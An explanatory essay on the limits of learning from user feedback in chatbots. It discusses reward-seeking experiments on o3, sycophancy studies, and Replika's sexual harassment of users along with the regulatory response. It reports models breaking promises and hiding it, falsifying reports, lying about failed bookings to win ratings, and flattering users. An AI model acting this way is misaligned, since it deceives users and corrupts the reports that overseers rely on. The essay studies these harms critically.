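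The team tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's behaviour therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a test that gave models an incentive to falsify reports and, on average, in harmless choices of coding style, though it was weaker on some of the coding tasks.

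OpenAI's summary of the research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a simpler example. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4.

These results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the grader was a program rather than a person. They don't show that a chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would pursue approval in the same way. In an online discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers suggested that the method could also be used to study sycophancy, but said the team had not explored this much. If models do treat users as graders, marking down a lie might teach a model only to avoid the lies that users notice.

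### Failures that users never see

The simulated booking assistant shows how this could happen even if the assistant has no beliefs about a grader. The user could read the assistant's messages but couldn't see that the booking tool had returned an error. The user tended to give a low rating when the assistant admitted the error, but rated it well when it claimed that the booking had worked. A real traveller would eventually discover the lie, but by then the rating would already have rewarded it.

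Collecting more ratings would not help in this case, because every user would have the same incomplete information and would honestly favour the same lie. In the therapy example, by contrast, most users could recognise bad advice and marked it down.

As chatbots do more work out of sight, such as editing files or sending messages, users have to rely more on what the chatbots tell them about that work. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues published, a late version of o3 promised never to use the editing tool, used it anyway, and didn't tell the user about the broken promise.

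Users' approval may have had nothing to do with that omission. Either way, a user who doesn't know about the broken promise has no reason to press thumbs down. The company can find such failures by comparing a model's report with the record of what it did. It could then reward the model for reporting errors, even though users would rather not hear about them. Checking a report against a written record of errors is easier than judging whether a remark about the weather was an attempt to stop someone from booking.

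### Whether long-term satisfaction is a better target

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback. This would help with harms that users eventually discover. In an invented example, the user rates the lie about a booking 0.9 today and 0 a month later, after missing the trip. An honest report of the failure is rated 0.3 today and 0.7 later, because the user had time to book elsewhere. The honest report scores higher overall only if the later rating makes up more than about 46 per cent of the total, so a small adjustment for long-term satisfaction would not be enough.

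But if someone likes a flattering companion as much after a month as on the first day, and always likes an honest one a little less, the flattering one will score higher however much weight the company gives to the later rating.

Ibrahim and colleagues found something close to this in a three-week study of 1,364 people, in which those who used a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Throughout the study, participants with the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them than those with the neutral version. They also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, until they felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They spent about as much time with other people as before, but by the end they were slightly less satisfied with those interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70).

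The difference is small and could shrink or grow over a longer period. But a company that only asked these people how they liked the chatbot would have concluded in every week of the study that the sycophantic version was better. It would have needed to ask about the rest of their lives to find the downside.

Frequent use is also poor evidence that a chatbot is good for someone, though companies may be tempted to measure long-term satisfaction by whether people come back. That measure favoured HH. In an earlier month-long study by OpenAI and MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Heavy use may have caused those outcomes, or lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more.

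A longer period also gives a chatbot more time to change what users want. Someone who gradually comes to share its opinions may sincerely approve of them. Williams and colleagues note that theoretical work predicts more manipulation when training rewards effects over a longer period. They found no significant increase in their own attempts with conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable for this to be reassuring.

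Delayed ratings also have practical problems. A user who is unhappy after three months may have had hundreds of conversations, and it would be hard to tell which ones caused the harm. Users who left because of bad advice might never answer the survey. A company could instead follow up on particular pieces of advice, for example by asking whether a booking worked or how a difficult conversation with a friend went. This would give it better evidence than a general satisfaction score, but it would be asking people to share more about their private lives.

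## What the work costs users and who answers for failures

Users who help correct a chatbot give up time as well as privacy. They have to read a harmful message before they can report it, and some find the process upsetting. The company gets unpaid work from them on a product they may already be paying for. All of this happened with Replika, where for several years some users tried to stop their AI companions from making unwanted sexual advances.

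### Eight hundred complaints

For *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Mohammad Namvarpour, Harrison Pauwels and Afsaneh Razi collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika from the US Google Play Store, from September 2017 to October 2023. They discarded very short reviews and, to save money, those longer than 68 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Software then picked out 35,105 negative reviews. GPT-3.5 searched these for complaints of sexual harassment, which the researchers defined as unwanted sexual behaviour that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. It flagged 1,040 reviews, and human readers rejected 240 as false alarms.

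The researchers sorted the remaining 800 by what had happened. A review could count under more than one heading.

| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, or requests for photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual messages followed by a subscription offer | 93 | 11.6% |
| Votes, commands to stop or relationship settings that failed | 85 | 10.6% |
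| Advances very early in the relationship | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

Some reviewers had repeatedly downvoted the advances without effect. Others still received them after choosing a setting such as "brother", which some had paid for. A few described panic attacks and sleepless nights. The chatbot also frightened some people by falsely telling them it was watching them through their cameras.

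The 800 complaints make up about 0.5 per cent of the reviews collected, and the monthly share peaked at 2.97 per cent in December 2022. Neither figure measures how often users were harassed, because most people never review an app and unhappy ones are more likely to. The length limit also removed the most detailed accounts. The reviews also can't show how often downvoting worked, since anyone it worked for had less to complain about. But they do show that some users were harassed even though they had tried the tools.

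### What Replika asked of users and what it changed

Replika asks users to vote down or flag messages they dislike, and warns that "it might take a little while to notice the difference". The warning is accurate, since votes are slow to reach a model, but it does little to help someone whose companion is threatening them now.

L.C. Kent, a user quoted in Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023), did not know he could type a direct command to make Replika stop. He told the chatbot he was uncomfortable and thought this was teaching it. Its replies seemed to get worse, and he deleted the app. Another user, "S", was a rape survivor whose companion told her it had dreamed of raping her. She set up a second companion and worked on the first until it became kinder, and she later found a gentle role-play with it moving. Her experience is good evidence that some people value being able to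 reshape a companion. But she still thought sexual role-play should not be the default, and to make the companion kinder, she had to return to the chatbot that had threatened her.

Complaints became more common as Replika replaced scripted lines with text from language models. They rose again around September 2022, when companions began sending selfies. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data. The company restricted sexual content, which users had been flagging for years, and complaints fell sharply. The restriction very likely caused the fall, since it removed most of what people were complaining about, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

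Replika's restriction on erotic role-play devastated many other users, some of whom considered themselves married to their companions, as *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reports. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, said the company meant to draw the line at "PG-13 romance", according to Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023). She later let anyone who had joined before 1 February 2023 switch back to the old version. In The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, she said it was difficult to make an unfiltered chatbot "really safe for everyone".

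That difficulty arises if everyone gets the same behaviour, but it is much smaller if only adults who opt in receive sexual content, which is roughly what Kent had asked for.

Replika may also have had a financial reason to let the advances continue. Romantic features required a subscription, at $69.99 a year, and reviewers described blurred underwear pictures followed by an offer to upgrade. Users who downvoted these messages were objecting to something that may have been selling subscriptions. Users' votes could also have made the problem worse. By August 2021 Replika ran on a model fine-tuned on user feedback, and Namvarpour and colleagues cite research finding that its main users were young men, a group more inclined to start offensive conversations with chatbots. If enough of them liked sexual replies, training would have spread those replies to people who wanted a friend, though nobody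 outside the company has tested this.

### Cheap for one person, expensive in total

A downvote takes only a few seconds, but the time adds up across many users. In 2023 Replika had about 2 million users. If each had received one unwanted advance a month and spent half a minute flagging it, the total would have been almost 16,700 hours a month, about as much as a hundred full-time staff would work. A few hundred reports would have been enough to show the company what was wrong, so most users would have read and reported the messages without telling it anything new.

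Improving the button can't prevent the exposure, because users have to read a message before they can flag it. Annotators also read unpleasant text, but they expect it and the company pays them. Replika's users received it in private, from a companion that some had sought out because they were anxious or lonely. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that people who depend on the app for support may put up with behaviour that disturbs them, much as an employee may put up with harassment to keep a job. An app is usually easier to leave than a job, but the comparison fits the reviewer who downloaded Replika to vent about anxiety and ended up in tears, and the companion users mentioned earlier who argued for hours and came away exhausted.

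Replika comes close to describing user feedback as unpaid labour. It tells people who answer its question about how a conversation makes them feel that "you're helping us train and improve Replika's AI", for the benefit of the whole community. Users can dismiss the question, and plenty of people are happy to help improve something they enjoy. It's much harder to call the work voluntary when someone is trying to make an unwanted advance stop. About 250,000 Replika users were paying subscribers in 2023, so some of them were paying for a setting and then doing unpaid work to make it function.

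In-chat feedback can also expose users' private information. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision by the Italian data protection authority, records that Luka, the company behind Replika, said it anonymised the ratings and chat snippets it trained on by removing names, addresses and other identifiers and shuffling the snippets. This makes it harder to trace a snippet to a person, but an unusual enough story can still identify someone. Luka also argued that it did not collect sensitive categories of data, because users shared such details spontaneously and this counted as explicit consent. Someone who tells a companion chatbot about an assault probably doesn't think of it as consenting to data processing.

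In its privacy review *Replika*, the Mozilla Foundation welcomed the chatbot company's promise not to use conversations for advertising. But it noticed that the privacy policy still listed "developing [their] business and marketing strategies" among the permitted uses of chats, and it wanted to know how much of the chat content was used for training.

### Who is in a position to complain

The people most at risk may be the least likely to send a useful report. Of the 800 reviewers, 21 said they were minors, although Replika is for adults only. They expressed disgust more often than fear, which Namvarpour and colleagues take as a sign that they understood where the boundary was. These children had recognised the problem and written a public review about it, so children who thought the messages were normal, or their own fault, wouldn't appear in the data.

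Children also have a reason to keep quiet. Replika blocks anyone it finds to be under 18, which is sensible, but a child who explains honestly why a message was so wrong may lose the companion. Some reviewers wrote that the sexual messages continued even after they had told the chatbot they were minors.

Someone in distress who already believes they are worthless may take a cruel reply as confirmation and see no reason to report it. Some people will welcome a harmful reply and may give it a thumbs-up, which would count as a success. For example, a model learned to target simulated gamblers because they rewarded encouragement.

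Users also need to know how to use the controls, and Kent didn't know the stop command. Replika shows the "Offensive" label only after a longer press, which people may not discover and which could be awkward for anyone with limited control of their hands. There is little evidence on language and disability. Namvarpour and colleagues read only English reviews, which didn't include the writer's age, gender or background. A company can learn more by comparing how often different groups send reports, but a group that rarely complains may have few problems or may be unable to use the form. Testing the same prompts in each language would help distinguish between these explanations.

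In *Beyond the prompt*, business lecturer Morraya Benhammou (2025) argues that users have more responsibility than most discussions of AI suggest. Developers and users share responsibility for how the models behave, on this view, because people's use of chatbots now feeds back into training. Users can spread an invented fact without checking it, or reward a model for agreeing with them. The argument is fair up to a point, since someone who publishes a chatbot's false claim about a neighbour has done something wrong, whatever the developer did. But Benhammou also writes that accountability weakens when people lack meaningful control over a system, and a user who receives an unwanted advance from a chatbot has almost none. Being responsible for how one uses a chatbot's output is very different from being responsible for its effects on oneself.

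Namvarpour takes the opposite view from Benhammou. He says in Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims* that people come to these apps for emotional safety, "not to take on the burden of moderating unsafe behavior".

### What users notice before experts do

Users should still be involved, since they sometimes notice harms that experts miss. Fan and colleagues review research on "everyday algorithm auditing", Shen and colleagues' term for ordinary people spontaneously getting together to test a system they suspect of bias.

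In 2020, Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic photo previews favoured white faces. They tested this by posting tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other to see which one the preview showed. Twitter's researchers then ran a systematic test and found a bias, though a smaller one than the most widely shared examples suggested. The company stopped cropping most photos automatically, so users didn't have to keep correcting their own previews.

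This worked partly because people could see each other's results. A thumbs-down is private, so a thousand people can flag the same fault, each thinking they are the only one, and nobody outside the company can count them. Replika's users noticed the sexual advances early. According to Vice, they had been complaining for almost two years by January 2023. The problem became visible because many of them complained in app reviews and on Reddit, where journalists and researchers could read the complaints. A company that wanted the benefits of user auditing could publish how many reports of each kind it receives and what it does about them.

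Many users also want more control for its own sake. Replika writes that users regularly ask for tools to make their companions more distinctive and for more influence over the replies. The angry reaction to the loss of erotic role-play is also evidence that many adults didn't want the company to make that decision for them.

### Dividing the work

The most promising proposals give users control over preferences without making them responsible for safety. Namvarpour and colleagues start from affirmative consent, which feminist scholars developed for relations between people. Such consent is voluntary, informed, specific, easy to withdraw and "unburdensome". A voting system fails the last condition most clearly, because having to refuse forty times is a heavy burden even if the forty-first refusal works. The researchers suggest letting users set firm limits at the start, having the chatbot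 check in during intimate conversations, and providing a safeword that always ends them.

The safeword would have to work outside the language model, because the model may fail to follow it, as with any other request. Ordinary software could recognise the word and switch off sexual content until the user turned it back on.

Replika already had some of what it needed to block unwanted advances. It describes a filter that sorts every message, from either side, into safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm, and it says the app takes the user's relationship setting into account. It could therefore block any message the filter labels romantic for a user who picks "brother". Some advances would still get through, because filters make mistakes. Suppose one reply in 50 is an unwanted advance and a user reads 100 replies a day. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the advances would reduce them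 from two a day to one every 50 days. It is reasonable to ask an adult to report that one, and the report would also show the company what its filter misses.

For self-harm, Replika had already gone further by replacing generated text with replies that its staff had chosen in advance. It had also trained its model on several hundred sample answers showing better ways to respond to racism, abuse and similar subjects, and found that this worked reasonably well in short exchanges. So the company did not leave the most dangerous topics to users' votes, and it could have applied the same reasoning to sexual advances much earlier.

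Another proposal is to give safety reports a separate channel and have a person answer them. According to OpenAI's instructions, a safety report in ChatGPT begins with the same thumbs-down that people use for minor complaints, and someone looking for help may not think to press it. Staff couldn't reasonably answer every thumbs-down, but they could handle the safety reports. If one in a thousand of Replika's 2 million users sent a report each month and each report took 15 minutes, the work would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time staff. A company with 250,000 subscribers could afford that. Kent also asked for reports to take effect faster, which staff could achieve if they were able to switch off a feature for a single account.

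Companies could also consult a panel that represents their users, instead of relying on whoever clicks a feedback button. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. A company can pay panel members, warn them about what they will read and let them discuss it, which removes much of the unfairness of learning from people in distress. It can also recruit people who rarely give feedback in the chat.

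A panel that mirrors the user base would include too few especially vulnerable users to measure their views precisely. If they make up 2 per cent of users, a panel of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, and their answers to a yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points. Recruiting 200 would reduce that to 7 points. The company could analyse their answers separately and weight them so that the extra members didn't distort the overall result. Even a perfectly chosen panel may like flattery, so it is better suited to setting defaults, such as whether sexual content should be off until someone asks for it, than to judging whether an answer is true or safe.

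### What the law requires of providers

None of the main laws that now apply to companion chatbots treats a feedback button as a sufficient safeguard. Italy came closest to requiring one. In June 2023 its data protection authority agreed to lift the block on Replika if the app's developer, Luka, met six conditions. The sixth was a plan for letting users flag inappropriate content, for example by marking a reply or rating the session, so that the chatbot would not repeat it. Luka replied in July that it had done this. But Vice had described Replika's "offensive" label in January, before the block, so at least part of what the regulator asked for already existed when people were complaining that it didn't work.

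The other conditions covered a clearer privacy policy, easier use of data rights and several measures to keep children out. One of these measures was a "cooling-off period" to stop children from entering a different birth date right after the app rejected them. The button was therefore in addition to the company's own duties.

Garante privacy's *AI*, a press release of May 2025, announced a €5 million fine against Luka. The authority found that on 2 February 2023 Luka had no proper legal basis for processing people's data, an inadequate privacy policy and no way to check ages. It also found Luka's newer age checks deficient. The fine concerns data protection and doesn't settle whether Luka was responsible for the harassment or whether the flagging tool worked. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model, which could reveal more about the use of feedback. An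 appeal against the fine was pending, according to the press release. Luka may have some reason for hope, because in March 2026 a Rome court annulled the same authority's €15 million fine against OpenAI, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close*.

California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and provide some extra protections for users they know to be minors. In September the state added SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that the law could set a national standard.

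Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. From July 2027, operators that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, publish a child safety policy, maintain a crisis protocol and undergo independent audits. They must also turn off lasting conversational memory by default. With memory off, a child's correction would usually be lost when the chat ended, but the operator would have had to look for the problem before the child encountered it.

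Adam's Law would protect an adult in Kent's position much less. An operator that identifies and excludes minors has to meet only the age-checking requirement and publish how it does so. Replika, which bans under-18s, could qualify if its age checks were good enough. Just asking for a birth date probably wouldn't be enough, because the state's proposed rules don't allow self-declaration when a device can't supply the user's age.

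Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, where this distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Because the ban covers effects as well as aims, it could apply to a chatbot that had learned to pander to vulnerable users even if nobody at the company intended it, although a court would have to decide whether a particular user's vulnerability was one the Act covers. The Act imposes heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk, but those duties won't start to apply until December 2027, and a companion app isn't high-risk just because people confide in it.

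Compensation falls under a different law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that the damage can include medically recognised psychological harm, and that courts may presume a defect in some circumstances. Namvarpour and colleagues also relied on a proposed AI Liability Directive, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025.

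Disgust or a ruined evening would not count as medically recognised harm, so most of the 800 reviewers would probably have had no claim even under the new rules. Someone with a diagnosed anxiety disorder might have one if they could show that the chatbot had caused it. The directive also makes manufacturers liable for defects that arise because they failed to supply a safety update within their control. A company that had collected thousands of "Offensive" flags about the same behaviour and left it unchanged would find it hard to argue that no update was needed.
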